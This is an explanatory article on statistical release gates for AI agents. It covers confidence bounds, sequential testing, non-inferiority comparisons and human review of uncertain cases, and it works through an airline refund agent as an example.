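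Rabanser and colleagues consider such definitions premature for agents in general, which may encounter any website or request. An airline's refund agent has a much narrower job. The airline knows which requests its customers make and how often, and it can specify which mistakes count as failures, so it can measure the same four dimensions on far more than 26 tasks of its own.

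## Automatic release gates and how teams decide now

Most teams with an agent in service did not base its release on a pass rate. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, of which 14 had an agent in full service and 6 were running pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers covering 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

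Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams evaluate their agents without a benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected results). They rely on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results between users who get the new version and users who get the old one. An A/B test uses real requests, so it avoids the problems with simulated customers. But it can't keep a bad agent away from customers, since some of them have to use the new version during the test.

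The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One wrote the tasks from scratch with experts, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Several teams explained why building a benchmark is hard. In regulated fields there is little public data, so collecting and labelling examples can take months. One company's tools and dialogue differ for every client, so it can't reuse a standard set of tasks. An insurance agent's mistakes may only be discovered much later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

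In the survey, 39% of teams compare their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or human staff, and 26% say no meaningful baseline exists. The most common evaluation method is having people check the agent's output (74%), followed by model judges (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and towards agents that made it into service.

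These teams mostly control risk by limiting what the agent can do. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some agents can only read data, and others propose actions that an expert has to approve. An agent that acts alone needs a more precise release threshold, but there is no accepted standard for choosing one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes acceptable failure thresholds as judgments that each project makes for itself.

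AI developers also review models before release, but these reviews concern misuse and loss of control rather than service quality. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments draw on evaluations, outside research, experience with deployed models and investigations of incidents. A high score can make release harder. When the model Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards. Passing such a review doesn't show that a model will apply an airline's baggage rules correctly.

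### A gate at 95% and 80%

A *release gate* is the full decision rule: the threshold, the test, the data and the possible verdicts. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a simple one for banks, insurers and hospitals:

| Pass rate | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | approved | the system allows deployment |
| 80% to just under 95% | conditional | an authorised person decides |
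| below 80% | rejected | the system blocks deployment |

The person in the middle row decides once about the whole agent and doesn't check individual cases afterwards. The design puts the gate in the infrastructure that runs the agents, so an application can't bypass it. The resulting certificate applies to one version of the code, model and rules, and changing any of them invalidates it.

The two numbers don't come from data. Luong Tuan and Sanyal call them "illustrative engineering parameters" that nobody has calibrated against incidents in real deployments, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%. Their framework also says that the required pass rate should rise with the agent's autonomy, but it gives only one pair of numbers. (Luong Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.)

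*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes another gate with similar thresholds, requiring 80% task success and a 95% pass rate on safety tests. Its designers chose these thresholds to balance stability against speed of release. They describe the safety threshold as near-zero tolerance, although it allows one safety test in 20 to fail.

A pass rate of 95% also means little unless you know what the scenarios cover, because an agent could pass every scenario and still break a rule that none of them covered. The pilot by Luong Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating scenarios from regulations and other information. The best covered 48.3% of a checklist of legal requirements on average, while the certificate is supposed to require 95%. When the researchers put deliberate errors into agents' instructions, scenarios from that method exposed only 40% of the errors.

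The paper describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screened new customers without affecting real decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with the United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If those were 29 separate cases, the pass rate was 93%, and the agent would have received the same "conditional" verdict as one that made two harmless mistakes.

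### Why a point estimate makes a poor gate

Both gates compare the measured pass rate directly with a threshold. That rate is a *point estimate*, a single value that doesn't indicate how uncertain it is.

Suppose the airline's manager wants an agent with a true success rate of at least 95%, and tests each candidate once on each of 50 independent tasks. An agent needs at least 48 passes, since 47 would be 94%. An agent with a true success rate of 93% has a 2.7% chance of passing all 50 tasks, a 10.0% chance of passing 49 and an 18.4% chance of passing 48. The manager would release this agent about 31% of the time, even though it falls short of the requirement. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would be blocked about 19% of the time because it got fewer than 48 passes.

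The first mistake, a *false release*, harms customers until somebody notices. The second, a *false block*, delays the airline's use of a good agent and makes the airline look for a fault that may not exist. With a fixed number of tasks, a stricter rule reduces false releases but increases false blocks, so reducing both requires more data.

The table gives the chance of release under three rules.

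| True success rate | At least 48 passes in 50 | 59 passes in 59 | At least 228 passes in 234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 93% | 31% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 54% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 97% | 81% | 17% | 44% |
| 99% | 99% | 55% | 99% |

If the manager required 59 successes with no failures, an agent with a success rate of 95% or lower would pass less than 5% of the time, but the manager would block an agent at 99% almost half the time. The 234-task test protects customers about equally well and passes nearly every agent at 99%. It still blocks more than half of the agents at 97%, which are good enough but hard to distinguish from agents at 95%.

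The 48-in-50 rule releases an agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% slightly more than half the time. Any threshold on a point estimate releases agents near the threshold about half the time, however many tasks there are. The manager can correct for this by requiring a measured score well above 95%, using a confidence bound to calculate how far above.

### How much a perfect record supports

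A release gate needs only a *lower confidence bound*, since an agent that turns out better than required is no problem. The calculation is easiest for an agent that never failed. If its true success rate is p, it passes n independent tasks in a row with probability

pⁿ

The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%. For any lower value, such a clean record would have been a surprise of less than one in 20. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

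lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes 50 of 50 tasks, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its pass rate is 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942. Even a perfect score on a benchmark the size of τ-bench's airline tasks therefore can't establish a required pass rate of 95% at that confidence.

Solving for n instead gives the number of clean passes needed to support a level L:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(L), rounded up

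When L is close to 1, this is about 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate. A tolerated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 clean cases.

If the agent fails some tasks, the lower bound is the value of p at which the agent would have a 5% chance of scoring at least as well as it did. This is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and *READY or Not* (2026), which combines agents with human review, also uses it. For 48 passes in 50, the bound is 87.9%. The manager who read that score as 96% would have evidence only that the agent fails no more than one customer in eight.

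The next table gives the number of independent cases needed to support each level with 95% confidence.

| Level to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The manager has to choose how many cases to run and how many failures to allow before the test starts. Someone who plans on 59 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 has had two chances to pass, so the risk of a false release is above 5%.

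The cases have to be different tasks, since repeated trials of the same task add little evidence about new requests. For a level of 99.9%, a team would have to write 2,995 separate scenarios and check their answer keys.

The same formula works for a single kind of mistake. If the manager counts only unauthorised refunds, 299 relevant conversations without one support a rate below 1%, even if other things went wrong in them. A conversation is relevant only if the agent had an opportunity to make the mistake, so a customer's question about legroom adds no evidence about refunds. How low the rate must be depends on how much harm the mistake does.

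### AgentAssay and its three verdicts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes a testing tool that computes this uncertainty automatically and has a third verdict for unclear results. The user sets these parameters:

- θ, the required pass rate
- δ, the smallest drop in the pass rate that matters
- α, the accepted chance of failing an agent that meets the threshold
- β, the accepted chance of passing an agent that has dropped by δ
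- a maximum number of trials and a time limit for each scenario
- a minimum *coverage*, which measures how much of the agent the tests exercise

α therefore limits false blocks, and β limits false releases. Bhardwaj mostly uses α = 5% and β = 10%, which accepts false releases twice as often as false blocks. That may suit a team that checks every small code change, but an airline whose agent can issue refunds would probably want the reverse.

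In the basic version, the tool runs a scenario a fixed number of times and computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold θ, "fail" if it is entirely below θ, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose θ is 85% and the measured pass rate is 90%. With 50 trials, the interval starts at about 79%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". It is still "inconclusive" with 100 trials. With 200, the interval starts just above 85%, so the verdict is "pass".

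The gate then blocks the release if any scenario fails, allows it if all of them pass and coverage is high enough, and otherwise refers the decision to a person. The coverage requirement is needed because an agent can pass every scenario without using all its tools. If the tests lead an agent to use only three of its ten tools, its tool coverage is 30%, and an error in an unused tool, such as the one for cancellations, could go unnoticed.

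Testing many scenarios also makes false failures likely. If a good agent has a 5% chance of failing each of 50 scenarios by bad luck, it has a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence for each failure when there are more scenarios. But all 50 scenarios also have to pass. Even if each had a 90% chance of a clear pass, all of them would pass only about one time in 200, so a person would have to make most decisions.

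The manager who decides inconclusive cases needs a rule too. If the team is under pressure to release and the manager approves every inconclusive result that looks good, the decision again depends only on the point estimate. It would be safer to treat "inconclusive" as "not yet", and either run more tasks or release the agent with fewer powers.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A test with a fixed number of trials runs all of them even if the agent fails the first ten. AgentAssay can instead use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each trial, this test divides the probability of the results so far for a bad agent by their probability for a good one, and it stops when the ratio is very high or very low.

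Bhardwaj gives an example in which a good agent passes 90% of trials and a bad one 80%. The ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, because a bad agent passes slightly less often. A failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. The limits follow from the accepted error rates:

fail when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18

pass when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105

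An agent with no failures passes after 20 trials. On average, the formulas give about 54 trials for an agent at 90% and the same for one at 80%, compared with 190 for the paper's fixed test. (The paper's own example gives 52, 34 and 109, but the last two don't follow from its formulas.)

A pass in this test means that the results fit a 90% agent much better than an 80% one, not that the agent has reached 90%. Twenty trials without a failure support a true rate of only 86%, and the interval method would need 35 such trials to pass the agent at the same threshold. An agent with a true rate of 85% would pass the sequential test about half the time.

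A manager who really needs 95% should therefore make 95% the *bad* agent in the comparison. Suppose the good agent succeeds 99% of the time, and the manager accepts a 5% chance of a false release and a 10% chance of a false block. The test then works like this:

- The agent passes after 71 clean cases.
- Each failure adds about 39 more passes to that requirement.
- Two failures in the first 25 cases block the agent.

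The sequential test would need roughly 100 cases on average for an agent at 99%. A fixed test with the same limits on both mistakes takes 153 cases and allows three failures. The sequential test can run much longer than its average when an agent is between 95% and 99%, so the manager also needs to set a maximum number of cases and count any test that reaches it as inconclusive.

The cases have to arrive in random order. If the easy tasks come first, the agent may pass before it reaches a difficult one.

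### AgentAssay's reported savings

Bhardwaj compared several ways to check for a regression, where a new version is worse than the old one. The experiment used four models and three kinds of agent: online shopping, customer support and coding.

| Method | Trials per check | Cost per check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | $0.287 | – |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 78% |
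| Sequential test with "fingerprints" | 20.3 | $0.059 | 80% |
| Full system, with stored records | 0 | $0 | 100% |

The 78% saving comes from an unusually easy case. Every trial passed and no agent got worse, so the sequential test stopped at 22 trials every time. An agent that sometimes fails needs more trials. The trials were also very short, with models generating an average of 106 to 561 tokens in each, far fewer than an airline conversation with several tool calls would need.

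A *fingerprint* is a list of numbers that describes how a trial went, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. The tool checks whether the average fingerprint has changed between versions. The paper reports that this check detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while counting passes and failures never did. But the experiment didn't include a known regression, so it can't show how many of the detections were false alarms. Experiments with deliberate regressions are still being prepared. A change in behaviour may also be harmless, or the improvement the team wanted.

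The 100% saving comes from analysing records of earlier trials instead of running new ones. This is a sensible way to look for broken rules in conversations the airline already has, but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't test a new version for regressions because that version has no recorded trials yet.

For routine checks after each code change, the paper recommends at most 30 trials per scenario. Thirty trials are enough to notice a drop of 15 points or more, but not to approve a release at a 90% threshold, because the lower end of AgentAssay's interval is only 88.6% even if all 30 pass. The paper also recommends a larger fixed test for releases, which seems right.

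### Testing again until the agent passes

Any gate becomes weaker if a team can keep trying. Under the 48-in-50 rule, the agent at 93% has a 31% chance of release on each attempt. With three independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.69³ ≈ 67%

and with five it is 84%. A better test has the same problem to a lesser degree. If an agent just below the required level has a 5% chance of passing, five attempts raise this to 23%.

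This can happen without anyone cheating. A team sees a failed test, changes a sentence in the prompt and runs the test again. Even if the change made no difference, the new run can still pass by chance. If the team reads the failed trials and fixes those problems, the agent may improve on these tasks but not on others, so the score no longer estimates how it would handle new requests.

The manager can limit the damage by keeping one set of tasks for development and another that nobody looks at until the final test. Each new attempt at the final test should use fresh tasks. The manager can also divide the permitted risk among a fixed number of attempts. Allowing a 1% risk on each of five attempts keeps the total chance of a false release at or below 5%, but each attempt then needs 90 clean cases instead of 59 to support a level of 95%. Recording every attempt also helps, because whoever approves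 the release can then see how many the agent needed to pass.

Checking the results during a fixed test has the same effect. A manager who checks the score after every ten cases and stops at the first good one has many chances to get a good score by luck. A sequential test avoids this because its limits account for a check after every case.

### No worse than the current system

An airline that already has an agent or a team of clerks can test whether the new agent is at least as good. This is often easier than justifying a fixed threshold like 95%. Errors in the tasks also matter less, because a wrong answer key or an unusually agreeable simulated customer affects both results, so some of the error cancels out. But the comparison requires a baseline, which many of the surveyed teams don't have.

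Finding no significant difference between the old and new agents isn't enough to justify a release. If the old agent passes 45 of 50 tasks and the new one passes 40 of another 50, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but this is weak evidence that the agents are equally good. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so a team that releases whenever it finds none has an incentive to test as little as possible. AgentAssay partly guards against this by returning "inconclusive" when there are too few trials to detect a drop of δ.

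A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The manager first chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and assumes that the new agent is worse by at least that much. The agent passes only if the data rule this out:

lower bound of (new pass rate − old pass rate) > −margin

Suppose the margin is 3 points. Both agents try the same 50 tasks and get the same score, but they disagree on six tasks, with each passing three that the other fails. The standard error of the difference is √(0.12/50), or about 4.9 points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about −8.1 points. The new agent fails the test despite its equal score, because the data can't rule out a loss of 8 points. If the two agents are equally good and disagree on 12% of tasks, a team needs about 820 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under 3 points. If the agents try different tasks and each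 succeeds 90% of the time, the team needs about 1,240 tasks per agent for the same chance.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, use a related comparison for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Their gate estimates the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse than the old one. By default, the gate blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%, sends the version to a person if the probability is between 50% and 80%, and otherwise promotes it.

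A limit of 50% is very lenient. It is nearly equivalent to checking whether the measured drop is less than 3 points, which again relies on a point estimate. A non-inferiority test would correspond to promoting the new version only when the probability of a drop larger than 3 points is below about 5%.

In simulations where the new version was worse, a simple gate based on point estimates promoted it 29.3% to 41.8% of the time. The statistical gate, with the settings meant for real decisions, still promoted it 22.2% to 35.1% of the time. Zeloni and colleagues let each customer change the margin and the limits, so an airline could make the gate stricter, but a stricter gate would also send more good versions to a person.

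A series of such comparisons can also miss a slow decline. If each new version may be up to 3 points worse than the one before, five releases could lower the success rate by as much as 15 points without failing a test. The manager should therefore keep one fixed version as a reference and also require every new agent to meet an absolute minimum standard. That standard matters most for unauthorised refunds, where being no worse than the current system may not be good enough.

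## READY: release with human review of uncertain cases

An agent that misses its release threshold on its own may still be worth releasing if people check the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Scale AI, a company that sells evaluation services, published a method for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) in September 2026, along with two healthcare benchmarks. READY is used to evaluate whether an agent and its human reviewers together reach a target, and at what cost.

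*Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, argues that an agent's score, such as 80%, is almost no help by itself in deciding whether to release the agent. The company also needs to know whether the agent flags its weak answers, whether a person catches the mistakes, and how much the checking costs.

### The success rate of agent and reviewers together

In the simplest arrangement, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. The business accepts the result if the confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise passes the case to a person. This is a *review rule*, which *READY or Not* calls an oversight policy. The share of all cases that end correctly is

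R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate of those cases, and h is the success rate of the reviewed cases. With c = 0.7, a = 0.9 and h = 0.95,

R = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.915

Out of 1,000 cases, 70 of the 700 accepted ones and 15 of the 300 reviewed ones end badly.

h is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review, not the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the agent was already right on 180 of the 300 reviewed cases. To get 95% of the 300 right, reviewers have to correct 105 of its 120 mistakes without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Without review, the agent would have got 810 of the 1,000 cases right.

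The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule that meets the target is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person.

### Choosing a rule and testing it

The procedure has five steps:

1. The company defines success for its workflow. It may require a correct answer, or a correct answer reached without breaking any rules.
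2. The agent works through a set of representative cases. The company saves each run, the agent's stated confidence, and whether the run succeeded.
3. On one part of the cases, the development set, the company works out R and the cost for every possible cut-off and picks the cheapest rule that meets the target.
4. It freezes that rule.
5. It applies the rule to the remaining, held-out cases. The rule qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on R is at or above the target.

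You can test every cut-off on one saved run, because the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it. Held-out cases are necessary because the cut-off that performs best on the development set does so partly by chance. If the rule fails on the held-out cases, a revised rule needs new ones.

READY also added a safety margin. For a target of 76%, the rule had to reach an estimated 81% on the development cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

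### Sixteen systems and 750 patient cases

The READY team tried the method on medical audits from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which were built from real hospital records. One audit question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the right blood tests, apply a published medical standard, and answer "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous". There are 25 such questions with 30 patient cases each. The team used half of the 750 cases for development and held out the other half.

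Nobody reviewed the escalated cases in this study. The team assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Here are the results for half of the 16 systems at a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy alone, development cases | Discrimination | Share reviewed | Estimated R | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
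| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.65 | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

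Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only because its rule sent every case to a person, which amounts to not using the agent. GLM-5.2 failed even though its estimate was above the target. Its rule accepted 89% of cases, so nearly all of R depended on the agent's measured success, and the lower bound was 3.5 points too low. Even perfect reviewers would have raised that bound by only about 1 point.

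### Why equal accuracy needed unequal review

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the development cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. READY attributes this to Sonnet's better confidence signal, which separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

Suppose, for example, that an agent gets 73 of 100 cases right, and people review the 30 in which it is least confident. If those 30 include 14 of its 27 mistakes, the agent gets 57 of the other 70 right. If reviewers get 90% of their cases right, R is 84%. If the agent's confidence is no better than guessing, the 30 reviewed cases include only about 8 of the mistakes, and R is 78%. People would then have to review 65 cases to reach 84%.

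Across the 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated (−0.12), so a company can't infer one from the other. The difference also affects total cost. Chatrath and colleagues report an average cost per case of $0.92 for Sonnet and $0.73 for GPT-5.4. With the review shares above, Sonnet is cheaper overall whenever a review costs more than about $2, which a clinician's review certainly does.

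The team chose these two systems because they tied on the development cases, but the paper's breakdown by verdict implies that on the held-out cases Sonnet was right about 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 69%. The tie was therefore partly luck, and some of GPT-5.4's extra review probably reflects lower accuracy rather than a worse signal.

Good discrimination also doesn't guarantee a low review share. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best discrimination score of all 16 systems, but it needed far more review than MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate. Agents tend to state round confidence values, so many cases share the same value and only a few cut-offs are possible. Qwen's rules sent 22.7%, 31.5% or 61.9% of held-out cases to review, with no available share between the last two. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values on the development cases. The team therefore recommends comparing systems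 over a range of targets instead of at a single one.

Some mistakes will pass any confidence cut-off because the agent reports high confidence in them. One audit included a case in which a patient with liver disease became confused and nobody had tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection. The right verdict was "not enough data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with confidence between 78% and 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right verdict but stated a confidence of 0%, so a review rule based on confidence would have sent its correct answer to a clinician and accepted most of the wrong ones.

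Reviewing only the cases where the agent's answers differ between runs wouldn't solve this. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report in a blog post, also called *CliniCARE-Bench*, that systems tended to repeat their wrong answers over three attempts.

### Why targets above 90% were out of reach

R is an average of a and h, weighted by the share of cases in each group, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The study assumed that h was 90%, and no system got 90% of its accepted cases right at any cut-off the team considered reliable, so no review rule could raise R above 90%.

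The safety margin lowered the practical limit further. A target of 85% required an estimate of 90% on the development cases, and at that level every system's rule sent more than 90% of cases to review.

Xue and colleagues summarise this by saying that reliability cannot exceed the reviewer's accuracy. That is true of these agents but not in general. If an agent gets 97% right in the half of cases it is most confident about, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, R is 93.5%, which is higher than the reviewers' 90%. Sending more cases to people could then make the results worse.

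The team repeated the analysis with other assumptions about the reviewers. The averages below cover all 16 systems and 31 targets up to 85%.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Average share reviewed | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | at least 85% |
| 95% | 44.6% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | at least 85% |

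The agents are the same in all these rows. An organisation with weaker reviewers needs more reviewing time and still can't reach the higher targets.

### The weakest reviewers that would do

Because the reviewers' accuracy was an assumption, the team also calculated how low it could be before a rule stopped qualifying. Write Y for the target and a_low for the lower confidence bound on the agent's success rate in accepted cases. The required reviewer accuracy is

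h_min = (Y − c·a_low) / (1 − c)

For Claude Sonnet 5, c is 0.704 and a_low is about 0.795, so

h_min = (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795) / 0.296 ≈ 0.677

Sonnet's rule would qualify even if reviewers got only 68% of the escalated cases right. GPT-5.6 Luna's rule needs 89%, just below the assumed 90%. I find this minimum accuracy the most useful number in the study, because a company can test whether its own reviewers meet it on a sample of escalated cases.

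The sample of escalated cases has to be large enough to show that reviewers are as accurate as the release rule requires. If reviewers get 90 of 100 escalated cases right, the 95% lower bound on their accuracy is about 84%. This meets the 80.5% required by GPT-5.4's rule, but not the higher accuracy required by Luna's.

### Would reviewers really get 90% right?

Escalated cases are harder for the model than typical ones. On the held-out cases, Sonnet was right on about 84% of those its rule accepted and about 55% of those it sent to review. To reach 90% on the escalated cases, reviewers would have to correct nearly four in five of Sonnet's mistakes and never overrule a correct verdict. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports a larger gap for wildlife photographs, where the model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it passed to people.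 Cases that are hard for a model may be easy for a person, but a company can't assume so. The value of h can also change with the cut-off, because a stricter rule sends people a different mix of cases.

Chatrath and colleagues collected some evidence on how well clinicians judge cases. Three AI systems first judged every case, and the majority verdict became the answer key. Clinicians decided the 11 cases where all three verdicts differed. When clinicians then checked a sample of cases, they agreed with the key on all 46 where the systems had been unanimous, but on only 18 of the 24 where one system had disagreed with the other two. Two clinicians who independently judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of the verdicts.

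If the divided cases resemble the ones a review rule would escalate, 75% is a more realistic figure than 90%. At 75%, only 5 of the 15 qualifying rules would still qualify, including Sonnet's but not GPT-5.4's. The 75% figure is rough because it comes from 24 cases, and the clinicians worked from the AI systems' reports instead of searching the records themselves. A disagreement with the key may also be due to an error in the key. Two of the three systems that produced the key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 tested, which may have favoured them.

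What reviewers see affects how well they do. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read through an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy. Hiding the agent's answer is also only a partial solution. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from relying on them too much, but increased false negatives.

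A company can measure all this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did so for people checking court cases and found that an AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%. If people review every escalated case in the held-out set, each case ends in success or failure, and READY needs no assumption about h.

### A limit on unreviewed errors

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, avoid the assumption in another way, by limiting the error rate among answers released without review. The reviewers' later performance therefore doesn't affect the calculation. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the agent's answers. A statistical test identifies which rules for choosing answers to review keep errors below the limit, and the company uses the one estimated to automate the most work.

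In a test on questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit, this method released up to 24% of the answers on average, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. With fewer expert judgments to learn from, it released only 2.5% of the answers.

READY's target allows a much higher error rate in the cases nobody checks. At the 76% target, about 16% of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet were wrong, as were about 22% of those accepted from GPT-5.4. Good reviewers raise R, but they don't help the people whose cases go unreviewed. A 5% limit on unreviewed errors would have ruled out every cut-off in the clinical study. A company can use both methods by setting a target for R and a separate limit on errors in accepted cases.

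### Limits on severe losses

Like a pass rate, R counts every failure equally, so READY lets a company assign a loss to each outcome and add a limit on severe losses. The rule must then meet both the target and the limit.

One option is to limit the probability of a particular event, such as an unauthorised refund. Another is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations one mistake costs $5,000, four cost $200 each, and the rest cost nothing. The average loss is $5.80 per conversation, but the average over the worst 1%, or ten conversations, is $580.

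To qualify, the upper confidence bound on this figure has to stay below the limit. READY calculates the bound by repeatedly drawing new samples from the held-out cases. With 375 cases, the worst 1% is fewer than four cases, and READY recommends a verdict of "insufficient evidence" when there are too few to judge. A sample with no severe losses is a greater danger, because resampling it can't produce one and the bound would be zero. For rare events, a direct limit on the probability is safer, since 375 cases without a severe loss support only the claim that the rate is below 0.8%.

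The clinical study set no such limit, but it did test a stricter definition of success, under which a correct verdict counted only if the agent had taken no forbidden shortcuts. The average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4 it rose to 41.6% and 46.9%, so the gap between them shrank by almost half. (The paper's text says that neither could then be deployed, but its table shows both qualifying.)

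Review rules can use more than the agent's confidence. The team also tried sending every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person, and expected this to waste reviewers' time. It needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% compared with 53.0%, because agents were wrong about half the time when they gave those verdicts. Similarly, an airline could have a clerk check every refund above a certain amount, however confident the agent is.

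### When a person steps into the conversation

In the clinical audits, the agent studied a fixed record and wrote a report. There was no real or simulated customer, and nothing happened until somebody accepted the report. In a customer-service conversation, the agent may promise and pay a refund before it states its final confidence. If the refund was a mistake, a reviewer who reads the conversation afterwards can record it but may not be able to get the money back.

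The confidence signal may also be worse. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence was little better than chance at identifying failures. If an agent gets 80% of conversations right, clerks get 95% right, and the agent's confidence doesn't help identify failures, the airline has to send two thirds of its conversations to clerks to get 90% right overall.

To prevent a wrong refund, a clerk has to step in before the agent calls the refund tool. The scaffold could pause the agent at that point so the clerk can approve the call, correct it or take over. The review rule then needs a signal available at the pause, such as the refund amount or the agent's confidence in that one action.

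This makes the testing much harder. Saved trials can still show how often a rule would have paused the agent at least once, because nothing differs before the first pause. What would have happened next is unknown, because the clerk's decision changes the agent's following steps and the customer's replies. A real customer may also get impatient or hang up while the clerk decides, whereas a simulated one will wait indefinitely unless instructed otherwise.

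*READY or Not* keeps the same target and held-out test when humans review uncertain cases, but the company has to run new trials under each rule it wants to compare. Testing five rules on 300 tasks would take 1,500 conversations, with a clerk available for each. A language model could play the clerk to save money, but its mistakes, like the simulated customer's, would affect the result. *READY or Not* leaves large-scale tests of such rules to future work.

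## A worked release decision for an airline refund agent

Suppose an airline manager has to decide whether an agent may handle refund requests without supervision. The airline and its costs, traffic and test results are invented, but figures with a named source are real. Clerks now handle all of the airline's 200 refund conversations a day. The agent can look up bookings, explain the rules and pay refunds.

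### The success rate that breaks even

A clerk costs the airline $5.50 per conversation and the agent costs $0.50, so each conversation the agent handles correctly saves $5. The agent's cost is realistic, since *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports average model fees of $0.11 to $0.51 per airline trial, including the simulated customer.

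When the agent fails, the airline still saves the $5, but it then spends an average of $50 on a clerk who sorts out the case, small overpayments and customers who don't come back. The net loss is $45. If v is the saving from a success, L the loss from a failure and p the success rate, the average gain per conversation is

p × v − (1 − p) × L

which is zero when

p = L / (L + v) = 45 / (45 + 5) = 90%

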